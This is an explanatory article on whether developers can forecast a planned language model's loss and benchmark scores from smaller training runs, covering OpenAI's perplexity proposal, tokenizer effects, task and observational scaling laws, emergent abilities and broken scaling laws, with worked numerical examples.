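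The published series gives the losses OpenAI achieved but not the forecasts it made beforehand, so it can't be used to back-test how well OpenAI forecasts a larger model's loss. OpenAI could make that test possible by publishing the forecasts alongside the results, which would reveal little more than it has already disclosed.

### Four weaknesses

Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a shared measure: figures from different labs are hard to compare, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

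The unknown floor is the E of the scaling law. Pachocki warns that as models approach it, progress will appear to slow while smaller gains in perplexity bring larger leaps in intelligence. Not knowing the floor also makes the forecast harder. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 0.06 of the 0.16 above the floor if the floor is 0.6, but 0.06 of 0.26 if the floor is 0.5. If the part above the floor shrank with compute at the rate in the worked example, this improvement would take about 23 times the compute with the higher floor and about six times with the lower one. So a developer that is unsure of the floor can't say with much confidence which planned run will reach the range Pachocki is worried about.

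Omitting advances outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, is in tension with the view that pretraining creates a model's abilities. A reviewer has to worry about what people can get the model to do, regardless of which stage is credited with making it possible, even if the ability to reason was arguably latent in GPT-4 all along.

Losses are hard to compare between companies because companies use different test sets, mixtures of training data and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Different tokenizers can make a comparison misleading even on the same test set, because perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 bytes equally well, each with a total loss of 240 nats. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, its loss is 0.80 per token. If the other's cuts it into 250 longer tokens, its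 loss is 0.96, which looks much worse. Dividing by the number of bytes instead solves this, and both models come out at about 0.35 bits per byte. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* (Taylor and McCoy) offers another way to correct for tokenizers. It reports that, after the correction, Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and happens to use the same tokenizer. Suleyman calls the access a special case and suggests that other companies may need to report bits per byte on different test sets.

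The Microsoft model also shows why nobody can simply put a rival's size into the formula. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion at a time, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Hoffmann and colleagues made their formula for models that use all their parameters for every token. Counting total instead of active parameters would lower the Microsoft model's predicted loss by 0.06, and neither count is right for this kind of model.

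The tokenizer problem may affect OpenAI's own series. thezvi reports a concern that the figures don't correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Without a correction, this would make the later models look worse than they are, which could explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries more broadly that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and says that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. With a small test set, a change in the training data that happens to help with those files could look like general progress. Using a fixed snapshot keeps the test itself from changing, but it doesn't prevent this problem. A reviewer can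 guard against it by asking for the loss on several test sets the developer didn't choose, and being suspicious of a trend that appears in only one of them.

A developer forecasting the loss of its own next run can avoid most of the problems with comparing losses, because it can keep the tokenizer and test set fixed and doesn't need other developers' numbers. These problems matter much more for a limit that applies to several developers.

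### The proposal of 30 November

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI adopted the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold and limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

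The post overstates what perplexity measures by calling it "our closest approximation of model IQ". An IQ score compares a person with other people, but nobody has worked out what perplexity on OpenAI's code would correspond to human intelligence, so Altman and Brockman can't yet use perplexity to state the limit they want.

The post has the same practical gaps as Pachocki's essay. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit lies, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for crossing it, and gives governments no specific role. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from private code. It also reports that Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability.

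### Why a loss forecast is not a forecast of danger

Suppose a developer repeats its small-scale runs with the planned method, back-tests the fit, and predicts a loss between 0.72 and 0.75 on a test set that the reviewer trusts. The reviewer then has good reason to believe that pretraining will go roughly as planned. But the capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network, rather than its loss.

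Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with dangerous skills. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on understanding a certain kind of software flaw. If the probability the model gives the correct token in those places rises from 10% to 90%, its overall loss falls by about 0.002. That change would be smaller than the error of even a very good forecast, but it could be the difference between a model that can't exploit the flaw and one that usually can.

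Lower loss doesn't guarantee a better model in other respects either. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, points to a January preprint in which Google DeepMind researchers made that argument. thezvi asks how much of the jump in mathematics came from the lower loss, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. That can't be determined from OpenAI's handful of models.

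A loss forecast is still useful if the developer can compare the planned model with an existing one. Suppose testers have fine-tuned and thoroughly examined a base model with a loss of 0.82, and the developer forecasts that a cheaper new run will end no lower than 0.85 on the same test. If the data are similar and the later training adds nothing new, the developer has a decent argument that the new model won't be much more dangerous than the old one. The developer can't make this comparison for a run meant to reach a lower loss than any previous model. Even Pachocki, who has seen more of these losses than almost anyone, doesn't claim to know what a model at 0.69 will be able to do.

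## Forecasting benchmark scores from small runs

A developer can also try to forecast benchmark scores, which are closer to the capability threshold than loss is but harder to predict. A score may stay near random guessing for a long time, climb steeply and then level off near 100%. Researchers extrapolate these curves in three main ways: through the loss on the correct answers, directly from compute, or from the scores of many public models.

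### Going through the loss on the correct answers

The two-stage method starts with a set of small models that share the planned model's architecture and data. The developer measures each model's task loss, which is how badly it predicts the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. It fits the task loss to the number of parameters and tokens, with the same kind of formula as for ordinary loss. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve from task loss to accuracy:

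accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here L is the task loss, b the score from guessing, a + b the highest possible score, L0 the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k the steepness of the curve. The forecaster predicts the planned model's task loss and reads its score off the curve. The method is attractive because task loss can fall substantially before the score rises. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 20% while a wrong one stays at 40%, the model still chooses a wrong answer, so its score doesn't change, but its task loss falls.

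The curve can magnify a small error in the predicted loss. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, a predicted loss of 0.80 gives a score of 62.5% if L0 is 0.8 and k is 12. If the true loss is 0.77, the model will score 69%, about seven points more. The same error of 0.03 at a loss of 1.2 would change the score by only 0.3 points. Because scores barely change on the flat part of the curve, small models there provide very little information about where the climb begins.

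Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The "ladder" was 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together used less than 1% of the two targets' compute. If training takes six operations per parameter per token, the extrapolation ratios were about 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

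Over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average forecast error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. Four forecasts for each model came within two points, including those for MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a description). The worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. They were too low by about 17% of the true score, which is the dangerous direction for an inability argument.

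Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. This cut the error on ARC-Challenge to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A developer writing a safety case has to choose which loss to use for each benchmark before the results show which works better.

The format of the tests also made forecasting easier. The testers counted the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice instead of having it write an answer, because models generally can't answer such questions by letter until they have several billion parameters. A test in which the model has to break into a practice server has no list of options. It may also have many correct solutions, so it isn't obvious which solution the developer should measure the loss on.

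### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

A developer can instead skip the task loss and fit scores directly to compute. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, in the same report that gave its loss forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller runs and extrapolated the mean log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The smaller runs used a thousand times less compute. OpenAI reported a predictable trend for the average, but noted that a larger model can do worse on an individual problem.

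The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. This kind of forecast uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only for problems that the small models occasionally solve. It therefore leaves out the problems that are hardest for those models, which may be the ones that worry a reviewer most.

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, use a similar formula for ordinary accuracy:

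−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the score, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 40% and one trained with 10^22 scores 60%. The values of −ln Q are 0.92 and 0.51, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.56. The formula then predicts 75% at 10^23 and 85% at 10^24. It assumes that the score will approach 100% with enough compute and that a single power law holds at every scale. Two data points, or even forty, are limited evidence for these assumptions.

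They fitted this formula to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. Over twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A small error in points can be large relative to a low score. On LBPP, another programming benchmark, an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

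In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues report an average error of 1.5 points for the direct fit, against 4.7 for a two-stage forecast with a logistic curve and 4.4 for one with a straight line. The two-stage fits often matched the smaller runs better but did worse on the larger ones, which they attribute to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the accuracy. A curve that fits the small runs closely therefore still needs a back-test.

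Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points.

| Test | Extrapolation ratio | Two-stage error (points) | Direct error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | about 80 | 3.8 | over 30 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | about 200 | 4.2 | over 30 |
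| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

Extrapolation distance is probably a large part of the explanation. The Apple team's largest fitting runs also used about three times as much compute as the top of Bhagia and colleagues' ladder. The team kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed at 20 and dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance. So direct fits seem to work well for short extrapolations when the small models can already do some of the task.

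Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs from task to task. Models trained only on web text stayed near chance in code and mathematics, so the fitted constants apply only to one mixture of data. The researchers give average errors but no prediction intervals, and they tested models straight after pretraining.

They also extended the formula to repeated attempts at the same programming problem. The chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts in a regular way that depends on training compute. The average error was 2.8 points on withheld results with more compute or more attempts. An attacker who can check whether an exploit works can have the model try hundreds of times, so a forecast of only the single-attempt score would understate the attacker's chance of success.

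### Using other developers' models

Observational scaling laws use models that already exist. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to the standard benchmark scores of 77 public base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way. Principal component analysis finds a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly general ability, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brings the total to about 97%.

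The method then links these ability scores to compute on one side and to the harder task on the other:

S = θ log C + ν

logit(E) = β·S + α

S is the set of ability scores, C is compute and E is the error rate on the harder task. The logit turns a straight line into an S-shaped curve. β and α are the same for every model, but θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Within families, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

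Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to fit the link to harder tasks, then used that link to predict how stronger models would perform. They report accurate predictions of GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted the gains larger models would get from chain-of-thought prompting, using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They registered their fitted laws in advance so that the laws could be tested on later models.

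The GPT-4 prediction is of limited help with a planned run because it started from the model's measured scores on simpler benchmarks rather than its training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. A developer with no model to measure must also predict the ability scores, which requires θ and ν for the new family. It can estimate them by training small models, but it is then extrapolating from small runs again, and the public models supply only the link from general ability to the harder task.

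That link depends on the same few abilities relating to performance on the task in the same way in old and new models. If a training method improved hacking much more than general ability, the forecast would be too low. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into it. Still, a reviewer can fit the link with 10 to 20 public models and use it to check the developer's forecast without the developer's data.

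### How many benchmarks behave well?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores on the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments against validation loss (loss on text kept out of training). Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores went up and down, got worse as loss fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or jumped in a way that is hard to extrapolate.

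Some patterns depended on details of the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's. One difference was that Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer choices. Changing the validation text could also reverse which of two training datasets appeared to improve scores faster.

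Lourie and colleagues sorted curves by shape. They did not fit them to small models and then measure the error on larger ones, so their result does not measure how often forecasts fail. Some of the 18 smooth curves might extrapolate badly, and a developer with a better formula might be able to forecast some of the other 28. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, cite the study as showing that only a minority of such scaling laws extrapolate reliably, which is a slightly broader claim than it supports.

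The Apple study by Krajewski and colleagues looks much more encouraging partly because it measured errors on larger models. It also used twelve popular benchmarks, left out runs close to chance and kept the data and training method fixed, whereas Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider set of tasks and deliberately compared different setups. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden, S-shaped climb as irregular because it isn't a straight line after the usual transformation, while Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula partly because it can fit that shape.

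So the two results are compatible. A developer that fixes its forecasting method in advance and chooses benchmarks on which small models improve steadily can often predict the scores of a somewhat larger model. It can't assume that a new benchmark will be as predictable. Proxy tasks for hacking or biological weapons have to resemble the harmful activity, whether or not scores on them improve smoothly with scale. A safety case reviewer should therefore want the method back-tested on each proxy task, and give little weight to good average accuracy over a dozen familiar benchmarks.

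None of these open studies tested a frontier-scale model, either. The largest target model in Bhagia and colleagues' test took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 4% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Anthropic's regulatory framework.

### Noisy scores and better signals

Even a perfect formula would sometimes miss, because a model's score fluctuates during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC-Challenge scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They suggest that such noise in the target model sets a lower bound on forecast error, so a forecast that comes closer than that is partly lucky.

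Forecasting errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the target model's score was noisier near the end of training (a correlation of 0.65 across 30 benchmarks). Noise explains less than half of the variation in error, so a benchmark with little noise can still be hard to forecast. Averaging over the last few checkpoints of each small run improved forecasts on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

Heineman and colleagues got a larger improvement by forecasting the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte, rather than the score. The error fell from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 1.0% on MBPP, a programming benchmark, but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. To predict how many problems the model will solve, the developer still has to convert the forecast loss into a score, which reintroduces the logistic curve and its errors.

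A different problem arises when the small models score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the questions so that weaker models get some of them right. It fits accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, then predicts larger models' scores without hints. This seems promising for dangerous capabilities, where small models may otherwise give no signal. However, the tests leave out benchmarks on which every model scored zero without hints, since predicting another zero would be trivial. A developer claiming that its next model will still fail at such a task, or will be the first to succeed, would therefore have no back-test to support the claim.

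Patel and colleagues measure how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's solution. They feed the model the solution one token at a time and record statistics such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the important steps in the solution. The method doesn't require running code or having the model attempt the task, so a developer could use it on solutions to tasks that would be expensive or dangerous to run.

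They fitted scores to these statistics during the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and predicted its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a fit to loss and 5.5 for a fit to compute. But on OpenBookQA, a science test, their prediction missed by 6.9 points, while the compute fit was almost exact.

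All of these points come from a single training run, so the result doesn't show that small models can predict a large one. Patel and colleagues say this is still an open question, and they haven't tested forecasts on hard reasoning benchmarks or agent tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) has a similar limitation, because one input to its predictor is the accuracy a model has already shown during training, which doesn't exist before the run begins. The predictor, a neural network trained on public checkpoints, had an average error of 1.99% over 66 tasks, against 3.56% for logistic scaling laws.

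### Choosing a recipe and predicting a score

Developers have a lot of experience with small runs, mostly from choosing between training recipes. They train a small model on each candidate dataset, see which does best, and use that dataset for the large run. The small models only need to rank in the same order as the large ones would. If three recipes would score 40, 45 and 50 at full scale and the developer predicts 25, 30 and 35, it will still choose the best recipe. But if the capability threshold is 40, the same predictions would wrongly place all three models below it.

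Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, show how far apart the two can be. Their method, rBridge, measures a small model's loss on a stronger model's written reasoning and gives more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, it put 80.8% of pairs of datasets in the same order as models with 1.2 billion parameters did. (Guessing would get 50%.)

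In another experiment, they fitted a curve from the rBridge results of a 1-billion-parameter model to the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They then changed the data, trained a new small model and used the old curve to predict how the larger model would do:

| Benchmark | Old data, actual score | New data, predicted score | New data, actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
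| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9 | 52.3 | 51.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 54.3 | 44.6 |

The method correctly predicts whether the new data will do better or worse than the old on all five benchmarks, but its predicted score for CommonsenseQA is off by 9.7 points. The error was in the safer direction this time, but the developer could not have detected it from the ranking. Fitting the curve also required an existing 7-billion-parameter model. A developer planning its largest run yet has no model of the planned size to fit a curve to.

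Heineman and colleagues' results, which cover many more benchmarks, also suggest that a benchmark can be good for choosing training recipes but bad for predicting a larger model's score, or the reverse. When they measured bits per byte, the small models' results put 94.5% of dataset pairs in the right order on ARC-Challenge, but the forecast for a 13-billion-parameter model was off by 8.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the small models' results put only 65.8% of pairs in the right order, but the forecast was off by just 0.6%.

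Even the order in which small runs rank datasets can depend on the training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a small model was trained on two versions of a dataset, a slight change in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) reversed which version looked better. This matters because the best settings differ between datasets, and developers tune a large run's settings to the data they have chosen. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of 23 data recipes had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking for tuned larger models.

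Wang and colleagues addressed this by training the small models with learning rates ten to a hundred times lower than usual, which raised the correlation above 0.92. This makes sense for a ranking, because very small adjustments remove much of the interaction between data and settings. But the developer is then training its small models in a way it would never train the large one, so their losses and scores no longer lie on the curve that leads to the planned model. A change that improves the ranking can therefore make the same runs useless for predicting the large model's score. Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 1 billion parameters and aimed only to get the ranking right.

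A developer could try to rank recipes by extrapolating a scaling law for each one, which would also predict their performance levels. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that laws fitted to very small models extrapolate successfully over one order of magnitude. At much larger scales, the ranking of two recipes depends on their estimated irreducible losses, and such estimates varied widely even when the fit was repeated on separate samples of 128 runs at each of four model sizes.

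A developer's success at using small runs to choose recipes shows that those runs contain useful information, but it can't support a claim of absolute inability, which depends on where the score falls relative to the threshold. It can't support a marginal claim either, because a new recipe that is correctly predicted to beat the old one could do so by two points or by twenty. For either claim, the developer needs back-tests on the proxy tasks themselves, over jumps as large as the one it is planning.

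## Emergent abilities and what they do to a forecast

A back-test can only use abilities that existing models have, but a new model might have an ability that its predecessors gave little or no sign of. Researchers call this emergence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, and most people use this definition. They argue that nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If dangerous abilities generally appeared this way, a developer could not defend the forecast premise.

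In practice, people use the word for at least four different things, which do different amounts of damage to a forecast:

- The scoring rule creates the jump. The model improves steadily, but the test gives no credit until it is nearly perfect. A developer can often repair the forecast by measuring something finer.
- The underlying curve breaks. Progress itself speeds up at some scale, whatever the measure. This defeats a forecast based only on runs from before the break, unless the developer can get data from the other side of it.
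- Nobody was testing for the ability. The model may stay below the threshold on every task the developer chose, so the forecast premise is true, and the model may be dangerous anyway.
- The ability was there already, and somebody found it later with a better prompt or some fine-tuning. Better testing of existing models makes this less likely but can't exclude it.

### The dispute over scoring rules

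One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped on the same test at about 10^23. The same ability can therefore appear at different scales in different models, and Wei and colleagues say better training data can lower the scale needed.

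Their most instructive example for a safety case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, with about eight times the compute, and it did better than guessing. A developer relying on GPT-3's failure would have been wrong about the next large model, despite having a flat performance curve and a plausible explanation for it.

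Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right, and multiple choice only if the right option gets the highest probability.

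They then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens were wrong in each answer. The jump disappeared, and the models improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, they found that every model did better than chance even under exact match, so the smaller models' true scores weren't zero. They also produced the effect on purpose in image networks. The networks' reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the networks appeared to suddenly gain an ability when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

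Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose scores were near random. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer free of mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since the model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives each option, the jumps disappeared there too.

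Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer, on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and still found a point at which it began to climb. They cite two other groups with similar findings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the literature, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps while other discontinuities remain. One kind appears among models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Some of these models acquire an ability and others don't, with few in between. A developer that trains one small model of each size could miss this, so it should repeat at least some of its small-scale runs with different seeds.

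*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. But the two sides are closer than the title of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the published examples look like products of the analysis, and they say explicitly that they aren't ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Later evidence fits this modest position well.

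A developer can forecast a finer measure, such as the number of correct steps, and then convert the result into a score. But the reviewer still cares about the score. Snell and colleagues point out that what policymakers want to know about may itself be all-or-nothing. For example, an attacker who gets 49 of the 50 steps in a break-in right may still not get in.

### Fifty steps that must all be right

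Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p^50. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same formula, with digits in place of steps, to explain the jumps in arithmetic.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 36% |
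| 0.99 | 61% |

A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.90 would look incapable, because it would have about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts at the full task. A developer that scored the individual steps would see that the model was already getting nine out of ten right, and could extrapolate from that.

Measuring the steps solves part of the problem because accuracy per step can follow a smooth curve, but the developer then has to predict that curve extremely accurately. If the developer predicts 0.98 per step and the model reaches 0.99, the score on the full task is 24 points higher than forecast, even though the error in loss is only 0.01 per step. The two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs differed by several times that amount, although they concerned ordinary text.

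The same thing happens when the developer extrapolates over a large jump in compute. Suppose its small models get 90% of steps right, and it estimates that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate. It would predict that after two such increases, the model will succeed on 28% of full tasks. If each increase actually cut the error rate by 60%, the model would succeed on 45%. With a threshold of 40%, the developer would have made an inability argument for a model that was above the threshold, because of an error in the slope that might be hard to detect in the small runs.

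Assuming independence also favors the developer, because it can underestimate the model's success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false for the tokens of an answer, and it is unlikely to hold for the steps of an attack. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on half of its targets and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.95, which corresponds to a success rate of 8% in the table, but it succeeds on about half of the targets. A model can also correct its own mistakes. If a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.95 learned to fix half of its errors, its success rate would rise from 8% to 28%, even though it got no more steps right the first time. The developer should therefore check its conversion from steps to full tasks on real models instead of relying on the formula.

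A developer could build its inability argument around a single hard step. If the model manages one of the 50 steps only 1% of the time, the whole attack succeeds at most 1% of the time, however good the model is at the rest. The argument would then depend on predicting when models will learn the hardest part of the task, which is where small models give the least information.

### Why early data can't locate a break

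Sometimes the underlying curve really does change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for this, in which several power laws join smoothly. With one break, it is:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here y is the error rate and x is the scale, such as training compute or the amount of data. The constant a is the error that remains at unlimited scale, while b and c0 set the level and slope before the break. The break is at d, c is how much steeper the curve becomes, and f is how gradual the change is. When x is far below d, the large bracket is very close to 1, so c, d and f have almost no effect on the curve and the developer can't estimate them from its data.

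How much warning the developer gets depends on f. Take a task on which models fail every time before the break (so a = 0, b = 1 and c0 = 0), and set c to 1:

| f | Score at a tenth of d | Score at d | Score at ten times d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 29% | 90% |
| 0.1 | practically 0% | 7% | 90% |

With f = 1, a model at a tenth of the scale solves one task in eleven. With f = 0.5, it would probably solve a few tasks in a test of 1,000. With f = 0.1, it would solve none in a test of any feasible size, and the small models' results would look the same whether the break was at ten times or a thousand times their scale.

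Caballero and colleagues tested the limit by training small networks to add four-digit numbers. The performance curve had a sharp break at about 415 training examples. To extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results from networks trained on at least 720 examples, even though each point was the average of more than a thousand training runs. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had unlimited runs, they still needed points up to about 415. A developer who stops short of a sharp break therefore can't compensate by doing more small-scale runs.

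In other tests, the formula extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69% of a set of image-recognition tasks and 75% of a set of language tasks. But most of the paper's fits used data from around a break, so these results mostly show that the formula can extend a curve that has already turned. A curve with enough breaks can also match any smooth set of points, so a close fit to the small runs is weak evidence about the large one.

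The developer therefore can't use the scores of its smaller runs to rule out a sharp break at a scale above the largest of them. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most extrapolation methods give only a single best estimate. Adding a prediction interval only partly helps, because an interval from a formula without breaks leaves out the chance that the curve breaks. The developer would have to estimate that chance from other evidence, such as how often the curves for similar tasks have broken.

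There is reason to expect at least some real breaks. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss another group's hypothesis that language models learn many separate skills and that larger models have room for more of them. A task that requires several of these skills would become possible only once the model had all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues find the idea interesting but unproven, and they accept that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to.

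### Making the ability appear earlier

A developer whose small models are all too weak to show an ability can try fine-tuning them on the task. Snell and colleagues found that this makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the models in which it appeared. This gives the developer results from both sides of the point where the ability appears, on an easier version of the problem.

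They worked with saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, and measured each checkpoint's strength by its loss. They used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical. With ordinary prompting, the checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model did little or no better than chance, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did better by the end of training. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model's checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted this formula to the results:

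E = k·(log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. To predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, they extrapolated D down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the correct loss. The researchers then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU, it worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about two times less on CommonsenseQA and CoLA. On GSM8K, the forecast failed at one intermediate cutoff but succeeded at an earlier and a later one.

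The test was also fairly lenient. Quadrupling the compute lowers the loss of a model of this size by about 0.08, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A forecast could therefore miss by its entire lead time and still count as a success, although many of the actual errors were much smaller. Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for programming problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

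They also tried a harder case, APPS, a programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, the ability would most likely appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this prediction because no such model existed, but it has the form a safety case needs, since it gives a range and specifies the training recipe.

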